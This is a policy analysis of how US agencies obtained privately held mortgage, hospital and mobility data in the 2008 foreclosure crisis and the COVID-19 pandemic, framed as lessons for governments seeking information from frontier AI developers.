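# Governments' reliance on privately held data in the 2008 and COVID-19 crises

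## What governments needed to know and which companies held it

In March 2009, two years into the foreclosure crisis in the United States, no federal agency could track late mortgage payments, or the industry's efforts to deal with them, for more than 60 percent of the market. That figure comes from *Foreclosure Crisis* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created in 2008 to monitor the Treasury's rescue of the financial system. Over a million homes had entered foreclosure in 2007, and another 1.7 million in the first nine months of 2008. The new administration had just announced a relief plan that included refinancing for an estimated four to five million homeowners, but it had no reliable information on why borrowers were defaulting or why so many reworked loans were failing again. The companies that collected the payments held much of that information.

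Governments ran into a similar difficulty in the COVID-19 pandemic of 2020. They needed to know where infections were rising, how many hospital beds were free and whether people were staying at home. Laboratories, hospitals and phone companies had most of the relevant records.

People who work on AI governance study the two crises because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the information about what those models can do. A government that wants this information has much the same options for getting it as governments had in the two crises, and those earlier cases give some idea of each option's drawbacks.

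### The life of a mortgage and its records

*Common Ground* (McCormick and Calahan, 2013), a working paper from the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, follows an American mortgage from application to final payment. A buyer applies to a lender, directly or through a broker. The lender checks the applicant's credit and usually commissions an appraisal of the house. At the closing, the borrower signs a promissory note, promising to repay the loan, and a mortgage, which gives the lender a claim on the property, called a lien. The lender now has the fullest file on the borrower, covering income, credit history, the appraised value and the terms of the loan. On many loans from the boom years, that file was thin or wrong because lenders had let borrowers state their income without proof. A local recorder's office keeps the deed and the lien, so anyone can look up who owns a house and who has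 a lien on it, but not whether the owner is keeping up with the payments.

After closing, the borrower deals with a servicer, the company that collects mortgage payments and handles late borrowers, often without owning the loan. The lender may service the loan itself or sell the right to do so. The servicer passes principal and interest to the loan's owner, property tax to local authorities and premiums to the insurer. Its fee averages about 0.25 percent of the outstanding balance a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mortgage Servicing and Selected Policy Issues* (2025). A loan generally counts as delinquent when a payment is 30 to 90 days late and as in default after that, though definitions vary.

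Once a borrower falls behind, the servicer tries to avoid foreclosure through loss mitigation, chiefly temporary repayment plans and lasting changes to the loan, called modifications. A repayment plan might spread the missed payments over the next twelve months, on top of the normal ones. A modification can cut the interest rate, lengthen the term or reduce the debt. The servicer therefore has records of the borrower's payments, its dealings with the borrower, what relief it gave and whether the borrower then kept paying. These were the records federal officials most lacked in 2009.

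The loan's owner may be the original lender, but subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit histories, usually had a different owner. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, put the value of securities issued against subprime loans at close to 75 percent of the value of subprime loans made in 2005 and 2006. In securitisation, an arranger, sometimes an investment bank, buys a pool of loans from a lender and sells them to a trust it sets up, a legal entity that shields investors if the lender or the arranger goes bankrupt. The trust pays for the loans by issuing securities to investors, who then receive the borrowers' payments. It employs a servicer to collect those payments, and often a master servicer to check the servicer's data and enforce the contract if the servicer defaults.

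Several parties therefore end up with copies of part of the servicer's records. The trustee, who acts for the investors, and the master servicer both have loan-by-loan reports on the pool. These copies could be very large. In May 2004 Wells Fargo's corporate trust department had 2.4 million loans on its database, with $608 billion outstanding, according to notes the bank's staff brought to a meeting with the Securities and Exchange Commission (attached to Williams, 2004). As master servicer, the bank supervised the firms that dealt with borrowers but had no direct contact with borrowers itself.

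Information also went missing between the companies that handled a mortgage. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that the lender knows more about the borrower than the arranger does, and that the arranger knows more about the loans than the rating agencies and investors do. Lenders, appraisers and insurers each give the file their own number, and a buyer of the loan receives only some of those numbers. When a homeowner refinanced, nobody recorded which old loan the new one had paid off. Servicers frequently lost information about troubled borrowers' circumstances when they handed the loans to firms that specialise in late payers.

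As a result, the lender's file (who borrowed, on what terms) and the servicer's file (who stopped paying) had no reliable link. Anyone asking which kinds of loan were failing needed both. As late as 2013, McCormick and Calahan found no single identifier that could connect the main federal mortgage datasets, even though one loan might appear in more than half of them. Researchers had to match records by property address or borrower details.

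### Why the federal government had no copy

Richard Neiman, New York's superintendent of banks and a member of the Panel, explained in testimony to Congress that the industry had no duty to report loan performance (Neiman 2009, *TARP Accountability and Oversight*). The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required lenders to report on applications and new loans, including the applicant's race and income and the property's location, but not on what happened to the loans afterwards. Yet lenders were already reporting late payments and foreclosures to the credit bureaus, private companies that sell credit histories. Both Neiman and the Panel concluded that a federal requirement would be cheap or quick to set up. That was probably optimistic, given the identifier problem, but the reports to the credit bureaus show that the data were not too hard to collect.

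Foreclosures had been handled by state courts and the county clerks who record property transfers. Many states and counties had never paid for systems to compile foreclosure figures, because foreclosures had not reached crisis levels since the Great Depression. Federal bank regulators relied on data the industry volunteered and on reviews of individual banks' books. They had never asked Congress for authority to collect more, and according to the Congressional Oversight Panel, none of them seems to have considered collecting the data its responsibility.

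The missing law is only part of the answer, because one agency had not collected figures from companies it already had authority over. The Federal Housing Finance Agency supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. It had no data on hand about how much the two companies lost when a loan went to foreclosure, or about how well their efforts to avoid foreclosure were working. The Panel said it was puzzled that an agency could oversee the soundness of two companies without knowing their losses.

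### Records, totals and the terms of access

The Panel wanted loan-level data, with one row per mortgage showing its terms and whether the borrower was paying, rather than totals reported by a firm. A disagreement between two regulators in late 2008 shows why the difference matters. Their joint figures showed that over half of the loans modified in the first quarter of that year were delinquent again within six months. The director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions, concluded that modifications could not work. The Comptroller of the Currency, who regulated national banks, replied that the figures showed only that these modifications had not worked. To settle the disagreement, they needed to know how each modification had changed the borrower's monthly payment.

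Coverage is the share of the relevant loans, people, hospitals or tests that a dataset includes. The Panel's 60 percent figure is the coverage of data on mortgages serviced by fourteen national banks and savings institutions, whose regulators had begun to track them together. The other 40 percent may have performed differently, since other kinds of company serviced many of those loans.

Holders rarely supply data without conditions. These conditions, called access terms, cover fields, frequency, price, permitted uses, onward sharing, publication and termination. Onward sharing means passing the data to another agency, another level of government or the public, and it tends to get little attention until somebody needs it. In the pandemic, for example, the terms on which states gave case data to the federal government could impede its sharing of the data with Native American tribes, whose members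 were entering hospital at over five times the rate of white Americans.

A government depends on a private source when it cannot do a task without it. This dependence is measured by what the government would lose without the source and how long a replacement would take. Price alone does not show dependence, because an agency may be able to replace an expensive dataset in a month but have no substitute for a very cheap one.

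### Phone locations, beds and tests in 2020

In the pandemic, governments also wanted a kind of data that health agencies had never collected. Telecom operators log which mast each phone connects to so that they can route calls, and the companies behind phone operating systems and apps collect locations for maps and other services. These companies could aggregate their records into mobility data, which show how much and where people move. Governments that had ordered people to stay at home wanted these data within days, and public bodies had no comparable source.

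Individual hospitals held the bed counts. In *Tracking COVID-19*, a Congressional Research Service report, Sekar and Napili (2020) found that there was no federal system to collect data on hospital capacity when the pandemic began, although Congress had long recognised the need for one. A 2019 act had called for a national network for health departments, hospitals and laboratories to share such information. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that the federal health department set up the network.

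Test results were an exception, because states could legally compel laboratories, many of them private companies, to report them to the health department. Every state did so for COVID-19. But states only voluntarily pass these records, without names, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. CDC's *Public Health Data Authority* states that the agency has no general legal power to require reports from states or healthcare organisations.

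Reporting was slow at both stages. Laboratories often lacked a patient's phone number, race or ethnicity because the doctor who ordered the test had not sent them, so health departments had to get the details from patients and clinics while cases were climbing. States, territories and a few other jurisdictions ran sixty separate reporting systems, and each could decide what to collect and pass on. GAO's *Public Health Emergencies* attributes inconsistent state case counts to the lack of common data standards. Unlike the mortgage regulators of 2008, who had no reporting requirements to enforce, the CDC had requirements in all sixty jurisdictions but no power to enforce them.

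### Five ways to get the data

Governments in the two crises got at company records by five routes.

| Route | What the government does | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Pays a data vendor, a company that gathers records from many firms and sells access to them under licence | Mortgage records |
| Order | Directs firms that it already supervises to report | Mortgages serviced by large banks |
| Accept | Takes what a company offers, on the company's terms | Mobility data |
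| Hire | Pays a contractor to collect records from many holders | Hospital capacity |
| Legislate | Passes a law that creates a duty to report | Laboratory test results |

Legal authority generally comes first when an agency chooses how to get private data, because it determines whether the agency can order a company to provide it. A bank regulator can demand records from a national bank but not from an independent mortgage company, and the CDC could not demand them from hospitals. An agency without this authority has to pay for the data, request it, or ask the legislature for the power to demand it.

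The number of data holders matters nearly as much. In 2006 the thirty largest servicers of subprime loans handled 89 percent of the outstanding balance, according to industry figures that Ashcraft and Schuermann reproduce. Requests to those thirty firms would have covered nearly all of that market, but no agency was able to send them to every firm. Similarly, a handful of phone companies could describe how people moved across a whole country. There are thousands of hospitals, too many for an agency to negotiate with individually, which pushes governments towards hiring a contractor or making a general rule.

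Legislation is a slow way to get data in an emergency, though less slow than one might expect. A company with a finished dataset can supply it as soon as it agrees terms with the government. In March 2020 Congress gave the health secretary power to require reports from laboratories for the length of the emergency. The department issued its instructions on 4 June and gave laboratories until 1 August to comply, according to Sekar and Napili. Four months is a very long time in an epidemic, although a new national reporting duty usually takes much longer to introduce.

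Some companies also had a stake in what their data showed. Foreclosure figures reflected on the mortgage servicers' own conduct, while figures on how far people travelled did not reflect on the phone companies', though they may have raised privacy concerns. Critics charged that servicers had little reason to modify troubled loans because, unlike investors, they did not bear the losses from foreclosure. Cordell, Dynan and colleagues (2008) examined this charge in a Federal Reserve paper. They found that servicers had made real improvements, but that some foreclosures still went ahead when both borrower and investor would have been better off without them.

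An industry in that position has reason to choose flattering totals. HOPE NOW, an alliance that mortgage companies formed in October 2007, reported 2.9 million "workouts" between July 2007 and November 2008. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that 63 percent of these were repayment plans, which left the loan's terms unchanged. The Panel also cited a study by the law professor Alan White, who found that 49 percent of loan modifications lowered the borrower's monthly payment and 34 percent raised it. The alliance's total counted both kinds of modification as help. A government has good reason to be wary of voluntary totals from a data holder with this much at stake, and to ask for the individual records, which it can check.

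## Buying mortgage records from data vendors

An agency without the power to make mortgage companies report could still buy a subscription to data vendors' loan-level records, which went back to the 1990s. It could then study individual loans without a new law and without relying on totals that the industry had picked. But it got only what the vendors had chosen to collect. In the mid-2000s, the purchased files left out much of the riskiest borrowing, and economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, drew a reassuring conclusion from them.

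### The four private sources

In its March 2009 report, the Congressional Oversight Panel reviewed the four main private sources of data on late payments and foreclosures. LoanPerformance and McDash sold data on individual loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade body, and RealtyTrac, an online marketplace for foreclosed homes, published counts.

| Source | Origin of the records | Coverage | Main weakness |
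|---|---|---|---|
| LoanPerformance | Trustees of securitised pools | Over 80 percent of subprime loans | Few prime loans |
| McDash | Servicers | 40 to 50 percent of subprime loans and a similar share of prime | About half the market missing |
| Mortgage Bankers Association survey | Over 120 lenders, voluntarily | 80 to 85 percent of all mortgages | No detail on individual loans, nothing on loss mitigation |
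| RealtyTrac | Court filings | Foreclosures only | Counts some homes more than once |

LoanPerformance collected its records from the trustees of private pools, which were assembled by firms other than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These records covered most of the subprime market, though the Panel qualified its 80 percent figure with "supposedly." Loans that banks kept on their own books had no trustee, so they were missing. Private pools also made up only 9 to 14 percent of all American mortgage debt before the crisis, according to *Housing Finance Micro Data* (Gerardi, 2020), a presentation by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

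McDash got its data from servicers, so its file included loans held by every kind of owner. Each record gave the borrower's credit score, the interest rate, how thoroughly the lender had checked the borrower's income, and whether the borrower had paid each month. Gerardi estimates that the file covered 50 to 70 percent of the market, depending on the period, which is higher than the Panel's estimate. Most of the servicers that supplied the data were big banks, whose borrowers may have differed from those of other servicers.

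The bankers' survey had the widest coverage and the least detail. It showed how many subprime adjustable-rate loans were late in a given quarter, but the Panel judged it too coarse to show what was driving the defaults. RealtyTrac counted filings, but a single foreclosure can produce several, and many homeowners with filings avoided foreclosure by catching up on payments, agreeing new terms with the servicer or selling the house. RealtyTrac also tracked completed foreclosure sales, which the Panel thought were a better measure, but these figures came with a long delay and RealtyTrac did not publish them.

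An agency could not solve the problem by buying all the data. The two loan-level files overlapped on securitised loans, and without a common loan number a buyer would have struggled to tell which loans were in both. Published foreclosure counts also disagreed. *Very Bad Things Happen When We Depend on the Same People*, a mid-2012 article on the progressive news site Truthout, cites one company's estimate of 91,000 foreclosures for January 2012 and another's of 71,000.

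### What federal agencies had

In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel used its powers under the bank rescue act to ask eight federal departments and agencies what they knew about foreclosures at the institutions they oversaw. It called the answers distressing. Some agencies had no data, most had collected little of their own, and those with data had done little analysis of it. The agencies that knew something mostly relied on the same two commercial files, LoanPerformance and McDash.

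The Federal Reserve Board appeared to rely entirely on data collected by others, although the Federal Reserve had plenty of staff to study the subject. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study of the central bank before the crisis, puts the number of professional economists at the Federal Reserve at around 500. Even the two regulators with the best figures, the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision, used an expanded version of the McDash service to track the fourteen banks and savings institutions they followed jointly.

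The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks, had been monitoring the loans of IndyMac, a failed savings bank. The Panel judged the agency's analysis much more thorough than any other financial regulator's, but it covered only one company's loans. The federal programmes that insure or guarantee mortgages could track their own loans, which made up roughly 10 percent of the market.

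State officials had meanwhile gathered figures from thirteen servicers that handled about 57 percent of subprime loans. They offered to coordinate with the Comptroller and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which turned them down. The Panel blamed rivalry over jurisdiction. So, through no fault of the data vendors, the country had at least two substantial public collections of servicer data and no arrangement for combining them.

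### The June 2005 presentation

The best-documented example of a government relying on purchased mortgage data dates from before the crisis. On 29 June 2005, when newspapers were already writing about a bubble, the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets interest rates, heard five staff presentations on housing. The economist Joshua Gallin compared house prices with rents and concluded that housing might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent, but Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought solid fundamentals could explain the prices.

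Andreas Lehnert, another staff economist, examined who would be hurt if house prices fell. His slides are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005). The first chart grouped borrowers by loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt on a house divided by the house's value. An owner with a low ratio has a lot of equity and can sell or refinance if money runs short. The chart combined servicer data from LoanPerformance with official statistics on house prices and total debt. In both September 2003 and March 2005, more than half of borrowers owed less than 70 percent of their home's value. The average ratio had fallen over those eighteen months, and Lehnert concluded on one slide that most borrowers had substantial equity.

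Lehnert then estimated how many borrowers would owe more than their homes were worth after price falls of various sizes. A 30 percent fall would put about 35 percent of borrowers in that position, compared with about 43 percent on the September 2003 figures, so households seemed to have become safer.

His second topic was interest-only mortgages, on which the borrower pays no principal for the first few years and then faces much higher payments. The balance of these loans in private pools had risen from $54 billion to $296 billion in two years. They made up nearly half of the 2004 California home-purchase loans in such pools, but the $296 billion was only 3.6 percent of home mortgage debt nationally.

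Finally, Lehnert went through the institutions that would bear the losses. The average loan that Freddie Mac guaranteed had started at 70 percent of the home's value and had since dropped to an estimated 57 percent. Private mortgage insurers had an unusually large cushion against losses. Investors in private pools held riskier loans, but a slide described those pools as "exceptionally transparent". Lehnert noted that some households were very highly leveraged, but he judged overall that the mortgage system "might bend, but will likely not break" if house prices fell a long way.

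Some committee members were less comfortable, according to transcripts quoted by Golub and colleagues. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said his supervision staff saw parts of the Florida market as "an accident waiting to happen". Edward Gramlich, a member of the Board, pointed to foreclosures in poor neighbourhoods. Another Board member, Susan Bies, noted that adjustable-rate mortgages had risen from 16 to 50 percent of new loans in a year. But William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested, partly as a joke, that property was too cheap. Institutional Investor's *Minutes Show Fed Underestimated Housing Risk* reports that David Stockton, a Fed economist, told the meeting that the staff were worried about housing valuations but did not necessarily see profound consequences for policy.

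House prices later fell by more than 30 percent in two years.

### The borrowing that the data left out

Gerardi points out that the chart of borrowers' equity counted only the first mortgage on each house and left out the large sums that owners were taking out in cash by refinancing into bigger loans.

Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second of $40,000. A file that covers only first mortgages shows a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent, which implies 20 percent equity, although the family has none. If the house's value then falls to $180,000, the file still shows $20,000 of equity, while the family owes $20,000 more than the house is worth. The file would not show negative equity until the value had fallen by more than 20 percent.

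Buyers took out many of these second loans, known as piggyback mortgages, during the boom. The economists Edward Glaeser, Joshua Gottlieb and Joseph Gyourko later measured their effect on total borrowing using home purchases in 89 metropolitan areas, about three million of them in 2005. Gerardi reproduces their results. The 75th percentile of borrowing in 2005 was 80 percent of the purchase price when only first mortgages were counted, so three-quarters of buyers had borrowed that share or less. It was 99 percent when up to three mortgages per house were counted.

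The trend was even more misleading. In 2002 the 75th-percentile ratio was 95 percent for first mortgages alone and 96 percent for all mortgages, so leaving out the other loans made little difference. By 2005 the first-mortgage ratio had fallen by fifteen points, while the ratio for all mortgages had risen by three. Anyone looking only at first mortgages would have thought buyers were becoming more cautious.

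These numbers describe new purchases, while Lehnert's chart covered everyone with a mortgage, including people who had bought long before. The error in his chart was therefore probably smaller than nineteen points. The extra loans also raised the average ratio by only six points in 2005. But foreclosures come mainly from the most indebted borrowers, whose debts the first-mortgage figures understated most.

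The missing loans were in the county lien records, which vendors such as CoreLogic and DataQuick compile and sell. These compilations now cover almost all of the more than 3,000 American counties and in some places go back to the late 1990s. They list the exact amounts of loans, including second mortgages and home-equity loans, but not the payments. An analyst who wanted both debts and payments had to buy two products and match them.

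Interest-only loans raised a similar problem. Lehnert's 3.6 percent figure covered only private pools, because LoanPerformance's data included only those. Lenders were also making more interest-only loans and selling them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which accounted for 30 to 50 percent of new mortgages during the boom. Gerardi later used McDash data to show this increase, but he writes that the Federal Reserve did not have the data to see it in 2005.

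Some of the most telling information came from Clayton Holdings, which investment banks hired to check samples of the mortgages they were about to buy and securitise. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Clayton had reviewed 911,039 loans in the eighteen months to June 2007. Clayton found that 28 percent did not meet the lender's guidelines and had no compensating strengths. The banks accepted 39 percent of those anyway. Clayton's former president told the Commission that he had shown the results to the rating agencies, which did not use them. Clayton was not a data vendor and produced these findings for its clients, so a regulator that subscribed to every commercial file would not have seen them.

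### Prices, contracts and RADAR

Purchased data were fairly cheap and fairly quick to arrive. In 2012 an anonymous official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told Truthout that the department paid around $300,000 a year for figures covering about 80 percent of the market. That is one person's account of one contract, but the sum is tiny compared with the cost of the crisis. The newest figures in Lehnert's presentation at the end of June 2005 were from March, with some from February. A lag of three or four months is tolerable for a market that moves as slowly as housing. The Federal Reserve's problem in 2005 was that loans were missing from the data, and more recent figures from the same file would have had the same gap.

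Most vendors kept their raw data from the public, according to Truthout, so outsiders could not check the figures that officials quoted. Within government, each agency or office needed a contract that allowed it to use the data.

The Federal Reserve dealt with this by buying centrally. In 2008, its regional Reserve Banks in Philadelphia and Kansas City set up a shared warehouse with records on more than 37 million active mortgages, some dating back to 1992. Larry Cordell, who worked on it in Philadelphia, proposed adding other consumer debts and the securities backed by them. The enlarged project formally launched in mid-2010 as RADAR (Risk Assessment, Data Analysis, and Research). The Philadelphia Fed's *2010 Annual Report* puts RADAR's size at almost 180 million mortgages, plus anonymized credit records on over 40 million people.

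Staff throughout the Federal Reserve System could now share one copy of the data. Frank Doto, who led the project, said that this brought "huge savings" on contracts and computing and made quality easier to control. A second team in Philadelphia advised bank examiners on the value of complicated securities, so examiners no longer had to rely only on a bank's own assessment. The Philadelphia Fed also appointed a group of data managers to make sure the Reserve Banks kept to the terms of the data contracts.

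Pooling got more use out of each purchase but did less to reduce dependence on the private firms that sold the records, which could still raise their prices or change their terms at renewal. From 2012 the unit reduced this dependence for the largest banks by collecting loan records from them directly.

### A supplier under a federal order

Vendors often have other business in the market they measure. Lender Processing Services, which by then owned McDash, sold mortgage delinquency rates to HUD. From 13 April 2011, it did so while under a cease-and-desist order from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and other agencies. Truthout reports that the order was issued partly because the company had executed inaccurate mortgage assignments, the documents that transfer a mortgage from one owner to another.

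The order concerned legal documents and did not show that the company's statistics were wrong, but in 2012 HUD had a reason to doubt those too. The company's report for April showed that foreclosure starts on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a part of HUD, rose 73 percent in a month to 60,000, while starts across the whole market fell 2.6 percent. The company attributed the rise to the many loans insured in 2008 and 2009 that were going bad. Inside Mortgage Finance's *HUD Looks Into Foreclosure Data Anomaly* describes HUD and the company trying to establish whose data were flawed. Truthout gives the company's count as 63,000 and the FHA's as 19,000.

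Whoever was right, HUD could challenge the number only because it insured the loans and had its own count. It had no such check on the rest of the market, where a vendor's error or deliberate distortion could have gone unnoticed for a long time. An agency that buys data would benefit from collecting a small independent sample, even at some expense, because it cannot otherwise tell whether the data are accurate.

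A conflict of interest can also affect what a vendor counts. RealtyTrac made its money from people shopping for foreclosed homes, who find a list of foreclosure filings useful even when many of the owners end up keeping their houses. But the same list is a poor measure of how many families lose their homes. This problem can arise without any dishonesty when a vendor's customers want different information than the government does.

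### Would better data have changed policy?

Gerardi argues that the shortage of detailed data led policymakers to believe, wrongly, that the mortgage market could withstand a fall in house prices. His earlier paper with Lehnert and colleagues complicates this account. *Making sense of the subprime crisis* (2009) reviews what analysts wrote during the boom and finds that they generally understood that a fall in house prices would be disastrous for the market, but thought it unlikely. Andreas Lehnert had also given the 2005 presentation.

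*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes a report in which analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers forecast losses on subprime loans, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2013). If house prices stayed flat in the near term, losses would come to 11.1 percent. If prices fell by 5 percent a year, a scenario the analysts labelled "meltdown", losses would reach 17.1 percent. Analysts at other banks produced similar forecasts, which were about as accurate as Lehman's for any given path of prices. The Lehman analysts were wrong about the path itself, since prices fell far faster than in their worst case.

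The Federal Reserve was in much the same position. Lehnert showed the committee a slide estimating that a 30 percent fall in house prices would leave about a third of borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. The estimate was alarming, even though it was too low because of the missing second mortgages. But even complete loan records would not have shown how likely prices were to fall that far.

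Golub and colleagues go further and argue that the Fed knew about the dangers but paid them little attention. They counted words in the committee's transcripts from 2003 to 2007. Inflation terms usually came up hundreds of times in a meeting, while subprime mortgages and the newer financial instruments were hardly mentioned until 2007. They found no evidence that the financial industry had captured the Fed's officials. They put more weight on the Fed's routines and on shared beliefs that interest-rate policy should aim at inflation, that investment managers would generally look after their own risks, and that the Fed could clean up after a bubble burst. On this view, a better chart would have had little effect on the committee.

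This goes a little too far, because Lehnert's reassurance depended on the equity cushion. It would have been much harder to offer if the chart had shown that a quarter of recent buyers had almost no equity. Committee members who were already uneasy would have had stronger evidence. Still, it is hard to believe the Fed would have changed course in 2005 because of the second mortgages alone.

The existing data also had a subtler flaw that affected forecasts of foreclosures. When a struggling owner refinances, a loan-level file records the old loan as repaid in full and lists the new one under a different number, with no link to the owner's earlier troubles. Gerardi and colleagues found that the rising riskiness of new loans could not alone explain the surge in foreclosures, and that falling house prices were central. Even given the fall in prices, models of individual loans would have predicted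 a smaller surge than the one that occurred. Models that followed each owner for as long as they kept the house would have done better.

Data about the banks might have mattered more than any of this. Gerardi cites 2019 work by Cordell, Greg Feldberg and Danielle Sass on where the losses fell. Subprime securities with the top credit rating lost less than 1 percent of their principal, around $5 billion. The damage came from collateralised debt obligations, securities that were backed in this case by lower-rated subprime securities. The top-rated ones lost 80 percent, or $325 billion, much of it at the largest investment and commercial banks. The vendor Intex sold data on how these securities worked, and Gerardi believes the Fed could have spotted the danger much more easily with that data. It could have shown how severe the consequences for the securities would be, though not when house prices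 would turn.

Purchased data had a clearer effect after house prices fell. In 2009 the Federal Reserve had to estimate how much each large bank could lose if the recession got worse, rather than predict whether a housing crash would come. It used the data warehouse that the Philadelphia and Kansas City Reserve Banks had built to help design a stress test, and credit-bureau records to model the losses. The test found that ten of the nineteen largest banks had too little capital, and $75 billion of new capital followed.

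## Ordering banks to report every loan

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, so it could order them to report mortgage data without a new law, rather than buy records or rely on the industry's totals. In February 2008 it ordered the nine national banks with the largest mortgage servicing businesses to report on their mortgages every month, and it published the first results in June. These figures were far more detailed than those the industry had published, but they covered only banks the OCC supervised. The OCC did not show which kinds of loan modification were working until spring 2009.

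### What was wrong with the voluntary figures

Public claims about how many homeowners were getting help came largely from HOPE NOW, an alliance of mortgage companies that surveyed its members. *New Comprehensive OCC Report on Mortgage Performance* (Dugan, 2008), a speech by the Comptroller, John Dugan, to a securitisation trade body, listed the faults of such surveys. Almost nobody checked the answers, and lenders defined prime and subprime loans differently, with some putting loans in a middle category called Alt-A. Some servicers counted any contact with a borrower about relief as help in progress, while others waited for a formal plan.

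These differences could change the totals a great deal. The State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group, formed by state attorneys general and bank regulators, collected figures from thirteen of the twenty largest subprime servicers. Its *Analysis of Subprime Mortgage Servicing Performance* (2008) compares the relief efforts under way in one month with those completed in the next. The completed efforts came to less than 40 percent of those under way. Servicers told the group that borrowers did not return the paperwork, while borrowers and their counsellors said that servicers lost it. Two firms with identical caseloads could report totals that differed by a factor of more than two, depending on whether they counted efforts in progress or efforts completed.

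### The order and its design

On 7 February 2008 the OCC met the nine banks, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. Its staff then discussed draft definitions with the banks and with HOPE NOW, and both the OCC and HOPE NOW changed their measures to make them compatible. The OCC (2008) sent its formal letter on 29 February. The banks had until 31 March to supply figures for October to February on a "best efforts" basis, and after that they had to report within 30 days of the end of each month. The OCC asked for monthly aggregates in the letter, but the report it published in June drew on records of individual loans.

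That report came out on 11 June, 103 days after the letter, and its newest figures were ten weeks old. This was quick for a new collection of this size, partly because the OCC had only nine banks to deal with, all of which had large computer systems and were used to its instructions.

Each month the banks reported 64 fields per loan, including the credit score, interest rate, unpaid balance, property value and payment history. The first *Mortgage Metrics Report* from the OCC (2008) covered more than 23 million first mortgages worth $3.8 trillion, or about 40 percent of all American mortgages. Outside investors held about 90 percent of these loans through securities.

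The OCC also set the definitions. A loan was prime if the borrower's credit score was 660 or above when the loan was made, Alt-A if it was 620 to 659, and subprime if it was below 620. Loss mitigation included only payment plans and modifications that the servicer and borrower had already agreed to. Dugan acknowledged that this rule would produce lower totals than other surveys.

Common definitions of terms such as "subprime" made new comparisons possible, which would have been unreliable if each bank had used its own definitions. In March 2008 new foreclosures on prime loans equalled 13.9 percent of seriously delinquent prime loans (mostly those at least 60 days late), compared with only 6.3 percent for subprime loans. Dugan suggested that this might be because relief programmes had concentrated on subprime borrowers.

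### One million borrowers or 167,000?

HOPE NOW claimed that servicers helped more than a million borrowers between October 2007 and March 2008. Bush administration officials cited this figure as evidence that voluntary efforts were working. American Banker's *Dugan Hits Loan-Mod Reports as Overstated* (2008) reported that the OCC had found only 167,000 over the same six months. HousingWire (2008), another trade publication, made the same comparison and quoted an analyst who thought either HOPE NOW or the OCC had to be wrong.

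Limited coverage explained part of this gap. The nine banks serviced 40 percent of all mortgages, so 167,000 borrowers would imply about 417,000 across the industry. But they serviced only 25 percent of subprime mortgages, which received 43 percent of the relief. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to about 525,000, still half of HOPE NOW's claim.

The press had also misread the OCC's number as a count of everyone helped since October. The exact figure was 166,879, and it covered the 135,973 repayment plans and 30,906 modifications in place at the end of March. The same report's monthly figures show 52,525 new modifications from November to March alone, so 30,906 cannot be a six-month total. New plans and modifications together numbered 254,240 over those five months. The OCC had no figure for new actions in October because it needed the previous month's closing position to calculate them.

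A fairer comparison uses HOPE NOW's estimate for the first quarter of 2008, which National Mortgage Professional's *NFCC and MSN Money release consumer survey results on Capitol Hill* (2008) gives as 502,500 workouts. The nine banks began 159,492 plans and modifications in those three months, 68,378 on subprime loans and 91,114 on others.

- Simple scaling: 159,492 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 399,000
- Subprime loans scaled separately: (68,378 ÷ 0.25) + (91,114 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 501,000

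The second result almost equals HOPE NOW's figure. The same method gives about 960,000 for all six months if October is set to the average of the other five, which is also close to the disputed million.

The match is this close partly because of luck. The calculation uses the OCC's banks to draw conclusions about the whole market, which the OCC warned readers not to do. It assumes that other servicers gave relief at the same rate as the nine banks, both on subprime loans and on the rest. It also counts all loans without a credit score as not subprime. Counting them all as subprime would raise the estimate to about 548,000.

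A larger sample gave a lower estimate. In their first joint report, published in September, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the regulator of savings institutions, counted 208,250 new actions in the first quarter at fourteen institutions with about 60 percent of the market (OCC and OTS 2008). That scales up to 347,000 for the whole market. Scaling up subprime loans separately takes some guesswork, because the report does not give the fourteen institutions' share of the subprime market. If the nine banks' 2.1 million subprime loans were a quarter of the total, the fourteen institutions' 3.1 million were about 37 percent. Subprime loans accounted for 44 percent of the relief in place at the end of June, and applying that share to the first quarter gives an estimate of about 445,000.

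| Basis of the estimate | Workouts across the industry, January to March 2008 |
|---|---|
| Nine banks, simple scaling | 399,000 |
| Nine banks, subprime scaled separately | 501,000 |
| Fourteen institutions, simple scaling | 347,000 |
| Fourteen institutions, subprime scaled separately | 445,000 |
| HOPE NOW | 502,500 |

The results for a longer period are similar. Inman's *Loan mods don't halt defaults* (2008) gives HOPE NOW's total for the first nine months of 2008 as 1.6 million. The fourteen institutions began roughly 746,000 plans and modifications in that time. Simple scaling of that number gives an estimate of 1.24 million, and scaling subprime loans separately gives about 1.6 million.

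Most of the sixfold gap in the headlines therefore came from the misread figure, the banks' limited market share and their small share of subprime lending. The unexplained gap is between zero and about 155,000 workouts a quarter. Any such gap could mean that HOPE NOW inflated its count, or that servicers outside the OCC's reach gave more relief. Even if the gap is zero, the count could be wrong, because errors in the assumptions could have cancelled out. Checking the count would have required loan records from the other servicers.

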